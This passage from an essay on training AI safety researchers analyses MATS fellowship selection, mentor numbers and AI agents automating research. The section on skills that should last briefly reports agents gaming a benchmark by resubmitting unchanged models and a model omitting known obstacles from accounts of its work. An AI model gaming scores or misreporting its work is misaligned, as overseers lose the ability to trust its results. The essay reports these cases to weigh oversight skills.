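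The agents' low cost strengthens the result. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the cost of training models, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Anthropic gives a fuller figure of $22 an hour for an earlier experiment, in which nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours on training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. They reached 97% of the score that would have matched training on correct answers. Even at $22 an hour, an agent costs about a seventh as much as a person.

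*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which describes that earlier experiment, says there are far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. If so, agents that take over well-specified work free people to pursue directions nobody has had time to try. The employers who told MATS they expected Connectors to become more valuable would then be right.

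Fellows did much of this research. Chen was in Anthropic's fellowship when he led the August study, and Wen and colleagues did part of their study through the same programme. Both studies support Bergal's point that newcomers can do valuable work quickly, but both aimed to automate a job that many other fellows are training for.

### What agents do inside OpenAI

Benchmarks suit AI agents because they give quick, clear scores. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers the messier tasks that the company's researchers delegate in their daily work. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours (reported by the news site Infobae, 2026). OpenAI cautions that researchers may have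 changed which tasks they delegate.

Agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. They completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. They completed 29% of assignments to build the environments in which models are trained and tested, according to the technology site iXBT (2026). Safety researchers do a lot of this work.

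These numbers give some reason to doubt the claim that OpenAI already has an automated research intern. An intern who finished a third of one-day tasks without help would need a lot of supervision. In the six months before the September report, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Even so, the researchers value their agents highly. In one poll described by Infobae, 27 of 28 preferred the company's newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer using a model from 2024. That is bad news for trainees who hope to be hired to carry out other people's ideas. But researchers in safety monitoring credited people with every central idea they named for OpenAI's two latest flagship models. Some in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, had developed ideas in conversation with an agent, and one of the researchers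 had no confidence that people's advantage in coming up with ideas would last.

### Whether AI can judge a research proposal

Research taste is the skill employers most want and find hardest to teach, so it matters whether AI has it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then scored the proposals again. The test has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had firm views. The best model agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

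The model matched the researchers on about 55 pairs, and a colleague would have matched them on about 71. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models. Most of them did little better than chance, including some of the best at general agentic work, which suggests that their skill at carrying out tasks didn't come with good judgement.

The human score also has limits. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The figure reached 77% after Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements and pairs whose scores differed widely. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, and the best model already scored 69% on pairs that addressed different questions.

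*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models had access only to literature up to 2025. Their proposals covered much the same tasks and methods as the human research but rarely used the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, found that the AI proposals fell furthest short in their chance of success. The comparison favours people somewhat, because failed research is less likely to be published. Still, it suggests that trainees gain more from learning to turn a topic into a plan that works than from learning which topics are promising.

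### Skills that should last longer

Teaching people to build good tests looks like one of the safer investments. In the August study, people chose the faults and the tests, and without them the agents would have had no target. Chen and colleagues name new or rare failures, for which no test exists, as the first way automated alignment could go wrong. The agents are more useful when someone can notice an unfamiliar fault in a model and devise a reliable way to measure it.

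Checking the agents' work is another. In the same study, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because agents had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. More capable systems may be harder to catch. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles when describing its work. An AI monitor can do much of the checking, but somebody has to decide whether to trust the monitor.

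Knowledge of government and the ability to explain AI risk should also keep their value, since even the commentator who doubted newcomers' prospects in research mostly exempted policy and communications. Practice in writing standard experiment code looks like the worst use of training time. But newcomers still need enough of it to recognise an agent's mistakes, and people have usually acquired judgement by running experiments themselves. A fellowship could keep some of that practice by asking fellows to predict each result before an agent runs the experiment. It could also have them score proposals separately and then argue about where their scores differ, as the researchers did for TASTE.

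The lead-time rule can account for this if each skill has its own date. Suppose AI takes over routine experiments in two years and research judgement in nine. If 70% of the value of a one-year fellowship's graduates comes from running experiments and 30% from judgement, the fellowship gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 8, or 3.1 useful years. With the proportions reversed, it gives 5.9. Judgement probably takes longer to teach, but a three-year programme with the reversed proportions would still give 4.2 useful years, and a longer one would still give more than the original fellowship if its lead time were under about four and a half years.

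## Count the people able to teach

The suggestion to raise a million children as alignment researchers came from a reader of *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a September 2021 chat. The reader asked how much it would cost to educate a million children to think like the people of dath ilan, in case advanced AI was still more than 20 years away. Dath ilan is a fictional world that Yudkowsky invented. According to LessWrong's *Dath Ilan*, its technology is no better than Earth's but its people are much better at coordinating.

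Someone replied that a million pupils would need about 100,000 teachers, who don't exist, and suggested building up to that number. Each teacher would take ten students through a five-year course, and one of the ten would then become a teacher too, so the number of teachers would double every five years. The plan began with 100 students, which implies ten founding teachers, and its author expected a million graduates in about 50 years.

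It would take longer than that. After n rounds of five years:

teachers = 10 × 2ⁿ

graduates so far = 100 × (2ⁿ − 1)

| Years | Teachers | Graduates so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 25 | 320 | 3,100 |
| 50 | 10,240 | 102,300 |
| 65 | 81,920 | 819,100 |
| 70 | 163,840 | 1,638,300 |

The total passes a million only between years 65 and 70. The school would need 100 founding teachers to reach a million in 50 years, so the plan's estimate may come from counting the first 100 students as teachers.

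The assumptions are also generous. The author defended them by citing experience in a system of mathematics teaching with six to 12 students per teacher, where 3% to 5% of students became teachers and a generation took three to six years. At the middle of each range, the number of teachers doubles every ten years, and ten founders produce about 7,000 graduates in 50 years. The plan also assumes that no teacher retires. If each taught only one round, ten teachers would train ten replacements and the school would never grow. And if each generation learned 90% of what its teachers knew, the tenth would know about a third of what the founders did.

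The plan's author saw a more basic problem: the world has no dath ilani teachers to start with, so doubling their number still gives zero. One person proposed getting round this by creating thousands of clones of the mathematician John von Neumann and raising them to think alignment is important. Another replied that the clones would realise its importance without being taught, but that there wasn't time.

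### The same arithmetic for fellowships

Fellowships have people who can start them, because working researchers can already teach what fellows need to learn. Some fellows later teach too. MATS lists Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, as both a former fellow and a mentor.

MATS cohorts in 2026 each had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, so two cohorts a year would train about 240 fellows. Suppose one fellow in ten becomes a mentor three years later. No former fellows would start mentoring in the first three years, and 24 would start in each of the next three. If each new mentor also takes 2.4 fellows a year, the intake grows, and more than 24 new mentors start each year from year seven.

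| Assumptions | Mentors in year ten |
|---|---|
| One fellow in ten mentors after three years | 327 |
| One in five mentors after three years | 677 |
| One in twenty mentors after three years | 199 |
| One in ten mentors after five years | 220 |
| One in ten after three years, but 10% of mentors stop each year | 171 |
| One in twenty after five years, and 10% of mentors stop each year | 78 |

In the top row, the number of mentors eventually doubles about every four years, slightly faster than in the imaginary school. In the bottom row, the programme has fewer mentors after ten years than it started with. The bottom row's assumptions are plausible, since people change jobs and a new employer may not want them to spend time on a fellowship. A funder could therefore gain a good deal by helping to retain mentors, which is probably easier than finding new ones.

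Actual growth was much faster than in any of these rows. Rocket and colleagues report that MATS had 20 mentors for 63 fellows in winter 2023–24. By summer 2026 it had about 100 mentors. Former fellows can't account for the whole increase. MATS trained 446 people in its first four years, so even if one in ten had become a mentor at once, that would be only 45. Most of the other new mentors were presumably established researchers whom MATS recruited. MATS can keep adding mentors this way only while there are more such researchers to recruit, and 100 mentors is already about one in twenty of everyone in the field.

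The number of mentors rose fivefold while the number of fellows per cohort doubled, so the ratio fell from about three fellows per mentor in 2023–24 to 1.2 in 2026. This may be partly because some mentors in the large shared stream end up guiding a single fellow. A funder who hears that a programme has recruited 50 more mentors should ask how many more fellows the mentors will take.

### Eighty-seven volunteers for eighty places

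Ryan Kidd of MATS has argued that a lack of mentoring limits the supply of new safety researchers more than a lack of money does. Yet MATS has more would-be mentors than it can use. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to admit 80 fellows. For the following summer, 115 people applied to mentor. Kidd reports that MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026.

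MATS doesn't have experts in every branch of safety research, so it asks outside advisers to judge prospective mentors. For winter 2024–25 it listed about 100 possible advisers, invited 30 and got 12, who came from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and grantmakers. The advisers scored prospective mentors from one to ten, mostly in areas they knew, and suggested how many fellows each mentor should have. The median applicant had four reviewers. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged seven or more, and picked some with scores between five and seven to keep the research varied and to offset any bias among the advisers.

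MATS accepted seven of 24 interpretability researchers, the lowest rate of any group, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control. Half the advisers worked on interpretability themselves, so hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain the low rate.

MATS ended up with 38 mentors and 77 fellows, three fewer fellows than it wanted, even though about 50 willing mentors had no place. Some of the mentors it accepted took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them. It tried to make up the difference by offering other mentors more fellows and by taking people from its waiting list, but this worked less well than it hoped.

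These figures show that many people are willing to mentor, but not how many of those 50 would have been good at it, because MATS chose its cut-off scores partly for quality and partly to arrive at 80 fellows. Somebody who scored 6.5 may have been a good mentor in a year with too few places. If many of the 50 were like that, money was the limit, and a grant for 40 more places would have put them to work. If most of them scored four, the grant wouldn't have helped. MATS hasn't published the distribution of scores, so a funder should ask to see it.

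Critics also wanted MATS to be more open about its advisers. One asked for their names, complaining that a tally of their employers and research areas gave outsiders no way to check their judgement. MATS had promised the advisers anonymity so that they would be frank, but it later got permission to name ten of the 12, including Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez, Buck Shlegeris and Hobbhahn. Several of those named are also MATS mentors. MATS disregarded any scores that advisers gave themselves, but letting leading researchers choose mentors will tend to favour research like their own.

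Mentoring a fellow also takes much less of a researcher's time than supervising an employee. Mentoring three fellows for two hours a week each over 12 weeks takes 72 hours, while supervising one new employee for three hours a week over 48 weeks takes 144. A researcher might have time to mentor three fellows but not to manage one recruit, which is how 87 people can volunteer to mentor in a field whose employers say they lack supervisors. At the same rates, 240 fellows need 5,760 hours of mentoring, but if all of them find jobs, they need 34,560 hours of supervision in their first year at work. Paying for more fellowship places uses up the spare mentors and makes the shortage of supervisors worse.

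### What a good mentor is good at

In MATS's survey of its alumni, 72% said that mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said this about their peers. The least useful mentors generally had very little time for their fellows or little experience of mentoring. The figure for peers is encouraging for anyone who wants to expand a programme, because each new fellow is another peer for the rest.

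Oliver Habryka doubts that most mentors can teach judgement about which problems matter. He thinks many who do good research don't know what the field most needs. Kidd agrees that mentors increasingly look for people who can carry out research, usually in machine learning, rather than people who know the strategic arguments. But he considers this an advantage. In his experience, even the technical mentors Habryka admires tend to think fellows can learn strategy and research taste on the job.

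After viewing the posters at a recent MATS symposium, one mentor found most of the projects shallow. The mentor had spent a 2017 internship mostly thinking about AI safety, wrote only a few blog posts, and believed that the time had helped later. For a recent cohort, the mentor picked fellows who seemed happy to do the same, but acknowledged that a visible result would do more for their careers. An applicant with no technical background said that mentors like this were very hard to find. An adviser's score of eight out of ten could describe someone who will teach fellows to run clean experiments or someone who will teach them to think, and these may be very different people.

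### How much a better supervisor helps

Good supervisors have successful students in every science, but this is weak evidence that the supervision caused the success, because the best students seek out the best supervisors. To measure a supervisor's effect, a researcher needs cases where supervisors come or go for reasons unrelated to the students.

Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, found such a case in Nazi Germany. In 1933 and 1934 the government dismissed about 18% of the country's mathematics professors because they were Jewish or "politically unreliable". Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 and Berlin lost 5 of its 13, while Hamburg, Munich and many others lost nobody. Waldinger followed 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics between 1923 and 1938, and compared how students' results changed in departments that lost professors and in those that didn't. He rated each department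 by the papers its professors had published before the dismissals and how often others later cited those papers.

Improving a department's quality by one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a department and the average, raised a student's chance of publishing their thesis in a top journal by 13 percentage points and their chance of becoming a full professor by ten. On average, 24% of students published their thesis in a top journal and 19% became full professors.

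Waldinger measured departments rather than individual supervisors, so seminars and contacts could explain part of this. But Times Higher Education reports that students whose own supervisors had been highly cited suffered most, which suggests that supervision mattered. Some of the harm may also have come from the disruption of losing a supervisor halfway through a thesis, which a student with a mediocre supervisor from the start wouldn't face.

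Established researchers depended much less on the people around them. In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of a professor's department did not affect the professor's output, although the quality of their co-authors did. If AI safety is similar, a funder with a limited number of desks near good researchers should give them to newcomers.

Kikuchi and Nakajima (2017), in *Evaluating Professor Value-added*, used the ordinary turnover of professors at a leading physics programme to estimate that a professor one standard deviation better raised the growth in a doctoral student's research achievement by 0.54 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that would lift an average student above about 70% of the others.

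Economics looks different. *Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2025) studied about 8,000 people with economics doctorates from eight elite American universities. Students tended to publish a lot if their advisers' earlier students had done so. But when the paper compared whole year-groups at each university as its faculty changed, so that students' choice of adviser couldn't distort the result, most of the apparent benefits became small or too uncertain to rely on. Only the advisers' own research clearly mattered. One more paper per adviser in the five years before graduation led to about 0.16 more papers per student. Students showed little sign of doing better when a star adviser moved to their university.

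Angrist and Diederichs also found no sign that busy advisers neglect their students. The busiest 10% of advisers accounted for about half of all advising relationships, and their students did at least as well as other advisers' students. Larger year-groups published as much per head as smaller ones. They concluded that these universities had plenty of spare advising capacity and could produce more research by admitting more students.

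These results are compatible with Waldinger's. Göttingen lost most of its mathematicians within two years, whereas the American comparison is largely between excellent departments and slightly better ones. This suggests that a fellowship would lose little by replacing an outstanding mentor with a very good one, but could lose a lot by replacing them with a weak researcher. An applicant's own recent research is probably the best single criterion for judging them, since it is the only attribute that still mattered in the strictest American comparison.

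A fellowship should be more cautious than an economics department about assigning more people to each mentor. A doctoral student usually has two or three advisers and several years to recover from a bad one, but a fellow often has one mentor and 12 weeks. The number of fellows per mentor is also a poor measure of how much time each fellow gets. In winter 2024–25 the median MATS fellow shared a mentor with two others, up from one other in the previous cohort. Sharing does no harm if the mentor has six hours a week to spare, but fellows will notice the lack of time if the mentor has only two.

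### What mentoring costs the mentor

Time spent on fellows comes out of the mentor's own research, but the fellows' work can make up for some of it. A mentor with three fellows might spend 72 hours in meetings and 28 reading applications and interviewing. Together, the fellows work 1,440 hours over the 12 weeks. If all of that work goes into the mentor's research agenda, the agenda gains more than it loses as long as an hour of a fellow's work is worth more than 7% of an hour of the mentor's. If two of the three projects produce nothing useful, an hour of the remaining fellow's work has to be worth 21% of an hour of the mentor's.

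Most researchers could probably clear either bar with a capable fellow. Mentors in winter 2023–24 seemed satisfied. When Rocket and colleagues asked how likely they were to recommend MATS to other researchers, they gave an average of 8.2 out of ten, and the benefits they mentioned most included helping new researchers and gaining experience as mentors. But the survey leaves out people who didn't sign up because they expected mentoring to be a waste of time. Some of them may be researchers whose own work is exceptionally valuable, and a funder should be slow to persuade those researchers to mentor.

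A mentor who once needed a fellow to run experiments can now give many of those experiments to AI agents. This makes the fellow's immediate help worth less, so the case for mentoring depends more on what the fellow will do after the fellowship.

### Making mentors go further

According to yams and colleagues, a mentor often has only one or two hours a week to discuss the technical side of a fellow's research. Research managers take over some of the other mentoring and help fellows work out what to ask. In principle, this could let each mentor take more fellows. If a mentor has six hours a week and each fellow needs two, a manager who takes over half an hour per fellow lets the mentor take four fellows instead of three.

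Mentors report smaller savings. In winter 2023–24 the median mentor thought research management had provided four extra productive hours, and valued it at $3,000. If those four hours cover the whole programme, they are a sixth of the 24 hours that one more fellow would take, at two hours a week for 12 weeks. So far, research managers seem to have improved mentoring without much increasing the number of fellows each mentor can take.

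Another way is to accept less experienced mentors, as AI Safety Camp deliberately does. One of its organisers says it sets a lower bar for project leads than MATS does for mentors, so it can run many more projects, and some of the leads learn to lead while their teams learn to do research. SPAR had about 300 participants in one round in late 2025, three times as many as MATS. Kidd would bet that the average SPAR participant has significantly less impact on research than the average MATS participant. Even if he is right, SPAR would have more impact in total as long as its average was above a third of MATS's, though differences in who applies make the two hard to compare.

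Inexperienced mentors also gain experience by mentoring. Kidd says that several MATS mentors, including Nanda, credit the programme with helping them develop as research leads. A funder could pay former fellows to help supervise the next cohort, with an experienced mentor checking on them once a fortnight. In the table above, raising the share of fellows who become mentors from one in ten to one in five doubles the number of mentors in year ten. Paying former fellows to supervise would also give employers more people with some practice in supervision, which they say they lack.

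AI tutors could make a bigger difference by letting each teacher take more students at once. If each teacher in the imaginary school could take 50 pupils instead of ten with AI's help, and one in ten still became a teacher, the school would produce its millionth graduate before year 30. In a fellowship, a language model can already explain a paper, find the bug in a fellow's code and suggest that a probe may be detecting prompt length. The TASTE test of research proposals suggests that it is much less reliable at judging whether the project deserves another two months. A mentor could therefore leave most explanation and debugging to AI and use meetings for decisions.

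A programme could test this by randomly assigning half its fellows to two hours a week with a mentor, and the other half to one hour plus an AI tutor that has read the mentor's papers and feedback on earlier projects. Researchers who didn't know which group each person was in would then grade the fellows' work. If the two groups did equally well, 100 mentors could take 480 fellows a year instead of 240, and the field wouldn't have to wait three years for new mentors. The extra 240 would then apply for jobs at organisations with no more supervisors than before, which might not be able to hire them unless AI also cut the time needed to supervise a new employee.

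## Decide whether training creates talent or finds it

A fellowship that admits only very able people will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. If 20 of its 30 fellows go on to do good research, it may have taught them how, or it may have picked 20 people who could already do it and let employers notice them. Finding talent is useful, because employers in AI safety are wary of hiring anyone whose work they haven't seen. But a trial of a few weeks could find many of the same people for less money. A longer fellowship, let alone a school, is worth its extra cost only if it teaches people skills they wouldn't have developed anyway.

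### How selective MATS has become

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to figures Kidd gave in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*. The 2025 rate was about 7% among applicants who completed every stage. For summer 2026, MATS received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers, a rate of 5.7%.

A lower acceptance rate doesn't by itself mean better fellows. If 100 strong people and 200 weak ones apply for 100 places, a perfect judge accepts 33% of them. With 2,200 weak applicants instead of 200, the judge accepts 4.3% but picks the same 100 fellows. Real judges make mistakes, so the quality of the fellows also depends on how well MATS can tell strong applicants from weak ones.

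### What an application predicts

The most detailed evidence is an unsigned analysis of MATS's application data, dated 10 May 2026. MATS doesn't seem to have published the same results under its own name, so they warrant some caution. Several of the analysis's summary sentences also contradict its tables, which are more reliable.

MATS gave applicants to three cohorts the same commercial coding test. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with who got in and with how mentors rated those who did. For admission it uses AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. For mentors' ratings it uses a correlation, which is 1 if the test puts fellows in the same order as their mentors do, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if they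 are opposite.

| Cohort | Coding test: AUC for admission | Coding test: correlation with ratings | Variation in ratings explained by the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| Early 2026 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% |

So people who did well on the test were more likely to get in, but among those admitted, mentors didn't rate the higher scorers any better. Each correlation is based on 57 to 71 fellows and could easily be off by 0.25 in either direction. Pooling the three gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a margin of error of 0.14, so a strong positive link among admitted fellows is unlikely.

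The last column comes from *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which combined the coding score with education, background and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for things like research independence and publications. A figure of 100% would mean the application predicted every fellow's rating exactly, and 0% would mean it did no better than guessing the average for everyone. The summary's figure of under 25% is wrong for two of the three cohorts. The table probably overstates how well applications predict ratings, because with only 55 to 67 fellows and perhaps nine features, random noise alone would produce a figure of around 15%. A standard correction lowers the three figures to roughly 0%, 24% and 12%.

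The unexplained part can't all be credited to training, because it also includes luck with the project, how well mentor and fellow got on, how generously the mentor marks, and ability that doesn't show on paper. Mentors rated fellows on four qualities, yet a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in those ratings. If hidden ability makes up a large share of the unexplained part, that favours trials, which let programmes watch people work before choosing them, over longer courses.

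A small result from summer 2026 fits this, when 23 people whom Neel Nanda had trained also went through the ordinary MATS application. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 of them failed the application screen, but eight of those 14 still had at least one group of mentors who wanted them. So did five of the nine who passed, almost the same proportion. Nanda may have been the mentor who wanted them, so this isn't independent confirmation of their ability. But it suggests that someone who has seen people work can reach a very different view from someone who has read their applications.

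### Why a useful test can look useless

None of this shows that MATS should ignore coding ability, because nobody rated the people it turned away. Using a test to select people can make the test look useless when only those who passed are compared.

In a small example, applicants get one to three points each for coding and motivation, all nine combinations are equally common, and later performance is the sum of the two scores. Across all applicants, the coding score has a correlation of 0.71 with performance. If a programme admits only people with at least five points in total, three combinations remain, and the correlation among those admitted falls to 0.50. Statisticians call this range restriction. Removing the low scorers leaves less variation in performance for the coding score to predict.

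In the example, coding and motivation were unrelated among applicants, but they have a correlation of −0.50 among those admitted, because anyone weak in one had to be strong in the other to get in. The same effect could explain why MATS fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings from mentors for commitment to the mission in all three cohorts (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), even if good programmers in general care no less about AI safety.

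The effect also shows up in the overall score that MATS gave applications in summer 2026. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* finds that the score predicted which applicants mentors would want with an AUC of 0.82 among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track, but only 0.68 among the 791 whose applications reached mentors. The first figure is too high because MATS used the score to decide which applications mentors would see, and the second is probably too low because most of the low scorers are missing. Range restriction was even more severe among 87 applicants who took a five-hour engineering test for the stream run by Anthropic and OpenAI, where the overall score and the test score had a correlation of 0.05.

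A student group at Yale had the same problem with its introductory fellowship in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Two of its organisers, McCurdy and Woodside, had noticed that some people who barely got in later became very active. They compared interview scores with later involvement, which ranged from dropping out to becoming president of the group. The correlations in four cohorts were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. They tentatively decided to start accepting everyone above a basic standard.

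Readers pointed out that the comparison left out everyone the group had rejected. McCurdy and Woodside replied that in some terms they had admitted most of the people they interviewed, so range restriction couldn't explain everything. That is a fair answer for those terms, but with at most 17 fellows in a cohort, a useful test could easily appear useless by chance. Their new policy was also easy for them to staff because former fellows could lead extra discussion groups, whereas a research fellowship would need extra mentors.

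A similar group at the London School of Economics found that its interviews did predict how well people would do in its fellowship. Applicants discussed an article and a few problems in small groups. Those who did one standard deviation better in the interview did about 0.74 standard deviations better in the fellowship's discussions, while scores for written applications did not predict this. The sample was tiny, but the result makes sense because the interview involved much the same work as the fellowship.

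The London group also compared the people it admitted to its fellowship with those it turned away. Those admitted were 35% more likely to take part in the group's other activities, but the difference disappeared after controlling for application scores. This suggests the fellowship found keen people rather than making them keener. But the group measured involvement only while the fellowship was running, and because scores largely decided who got in, few admitted and rejected applicants had similar enough scores to compare.

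MATS could get a better answer by giving ten of its 120 places to randomly chosen applicants just below the cutoff, without telling their mentors. If those ten did as well as the rest, the cutoff would be doing little good. MATS would lose very little by trying this if, as the analysis of its data suggests, ranking the best applicants is largely guesswork.

### What alumni credit

In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 of the 123 respondents said they were helped by an increase in research or technical skill, 30 by a stronger CV, 24 by professional contacts, 21 by a reference from their mentor and 13 by individual support from MATS staff. Skill was the most common single answer, although the CV, contacts and references had 75 mentions between them. The survey's written summary says alumni named skill less often than contacts and credentials, which is true only if those mentions are added together.

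An earlier survey had similar results. In 2024, MATS asked alumni who had got past the first round of a job application how the programme had helped. Of these, 49% mentioned skills and 38% mentioned credentials that employers could recognise. One person thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job.

These answers are the best evidence that MATS creates some ability, but it isn't very strong. Successful and enthusiastic alumni are more likely to reply, and people who remember learning a lot can't easily tell how much they would have learned elsewhere. A better CV may help one applicant only by displacing another. A mentor's reference does more for the field, because it gives an employer accurate information that would otherwise take months to discover.

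In summer 2026, mentors wanted 15.2% of those who had applied to MATS before, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Among empirical-track applicants whose applications reached mentors, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%. Returning applicants may have improved by learning outside the programme, or the weaker ones may have given up, leaving those who had always been close to the standard. The data can't separate these explanations.

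### Whether prestige attracts careerists

A famous programme finds more talent, but it may also attract people who mainly want it on their CV. Oliver Habryka thinks this has happened to MATS. He said in 2025 that the quality of the median participant had obviously fallen over the last few cohorts, and that half the participants couldn't really explain at the end of the programme why AI might threaten humanity's survival. In his view, well-paid machine-learning jobs are the main influence on programmes like MATS, so it will attract and reward people who want those jobs.

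Kidd replied that in his experience Habryka's claim about half the participants was wrong, and that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all risen consistently. He thought fellows were probably spending more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, and he welcomed that.

The selection data give Kidd only limited support. Coding scores didn't predict ratings among fellows, so a rise in those scores is weak evidence. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows flat average ratings for the three cohorts before Kidd wrote (7.20, 7.34 and 7.16 out of ten) and an average of 7.52 for the one after. Even a rise in ratings would not convince Habryka, since he suspects that newer mentors are mostly looking for skill in machine learning.

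Simon Lermen had seen more of the fellows than most critics, because he took part in both summer 2023 and summer 2025. He guessed that quality had gone down slightly. In the earlier cohort he met a few people who impressed him greatly and more who were very incompetent. He called Habryka's claim "sadly somewhat true", since some of the 2025 fellows seemed never to have thought about the danger, but he believed most were very concerned. This is one person's memory of two summers, but if it's accurate, Kidd and Habryka could both be right, because the average fellow may have become more competent while outstanding ones became rarer. The loss of outstanding fellows should worry a funder who thinks a handful of people do most of the important work.

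Another participant in the discussion suggested an innocent explanation: people who had cared about AI safety for years applied to the first few cohorts, so later and larger ones were bound to contain fewer of them. If so, the later fellows are new to the subject rather than careerists, and a programme should teach them the arguments instead of screening them out.

It is hard to screen applicants for motive. In 2023 Kidd explained that MATS deliberately paid much less than its median fellow could earn in an industry internship, and asked application questions that took serious thought about AI safety. Low pay deters people who want money now, but not those who see three months at MATS as a route to a lucrative job. In its summer 2026 application, MATS asked people to rank the risks from AI and scored how closely their order matched a reference list. That should identify applicants who know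 nothing about the subject, but a careerist could learn the expected order in an afternoon, and a thoughtful person who disagreed with it would lose marks.

A fellow's motives matter more after a fellowship than during it. Someone who is only curious about language models can still run excellent experiments for a mentor who worries about catastrophe, but the mentor stops choosing the projects when the fellowship ends.

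### Four-week trials and twelve-week fellowships

Employers disagree about how long they need to watch candidates. Some of those Teichman interviewed said that three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials purely for hiring, which would produce less research but let them screen four to five times as many people. A 12-week place has room for only three such trials, so screening that many would also require spending less on each person.

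The choice between a 12-week fellowship and four-week trials depends on how well the trials identify good researchers and how much the fellowship teaches. A fellowship with 30 places uses 360 weeks in total, enough for 90 trials. If one applicant in five can already do good research, the fellowship admits six such people and the trials include 18. If the trials identify 70% of them, they find about 13, and the fellowship matches that only if it turns 28% of its other 24 fellows into good researchers. If the trials identify only 40%, they find about seven, and the fellowship needs to turn just 5% of the other 24 into good researchers to match that.

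A four-week trial is probably long enough to judge whether someone works quickly, writes careful code and takes criticism well. It's unlikely to show whether they can choose their own research questions, since some employers can't tell after three months. Trials therefore suit Iterators better than Connectors.

A school does badly in this comparison. A three-year course with 45 weeks a year takes 135 weeks per student, so 360 weeks would cover fewer than three students. If a week of school cost a fifth as much as a week of fellowship, the same money would educate 13 people, and all of them would have to become good researchers to match the more successful set of trials. The school becomes more attractive once trials have found most of the people who are already able. MATS seems far from that point, with more than 2,000 applicants for 126 places, but Zurek found that many programmes can't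 fill their places, which suggests that the point may be closer than it looks.

Trials have another advantage as AI makes paper applications less reliable, because four weeks of work alongside someone who asks questions is harder to fake. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one recruiter describes applicants who couldn't talk about the experience listed on their own CVs. The test of research taste that MATS gave in summer 2026 was informative, since mentors wanted 47% of those in the top grade and 12% of those in the bottom one. But of the 393 people who took it, MATS flagged 24 for misusing AI, and those 24 scored about as high on average as the top grade.

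Some organisations already use trials in hiring. METR typically includes a paid in-person trial of about two days. MIRI's technical governance team planned a programme for 2026 that was something between a trial and a fellowship. It offered $1,200 a week for eight weeks, with the first week spent choosing a project, and one of its main goals was to find full-time staff (Brewer and Barnett, 2025, *Announcing*).

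However, trials are hard on people who already have jobs. Someone with a family may resign for a fellowship with a good chance of a long extension, but not for a four-week trial with a one-in-five chance of a job. Work tests that require several days in person already cause travel and visa problems.

Fellowships could also do more to identify talent without becoming shorter. Teichman's interviewees wanted every fellow to leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would take perhaps an hour per fellow. Employers would probably learn little from the separate scores, since mentors' existing ratings mostly reflect one overall impression, but a frank overall judgement from someone they trust would still be valuable.

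A funder who thinks MATS mainly finds talent could also ask it to grant fewer extensions. Extending 50 of every 100 fellows by 26 weeks, instead of the current 75, would free 650 weeks, the equivalent of 54 new 12-week places. The new fellows would need more of their mentors' time than fellows on extensions do, and the 25 who no longer got extensions would have less chance to finish their papers.

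## Measure what a programme added, and any harm

About 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety or security, but a funder needs to know how many of them work there because of MATS. If 55 of every 100 fellows would have entered the field anyway, MATS added 25 people rather than 80. If all 80 would have entered it anyway, MATS at most brought them in sooner or made them better at their jobs. Nearly all the published evidence on training programmes consists of alumni counts, which can't distinguish these cases.

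### Where alumni go

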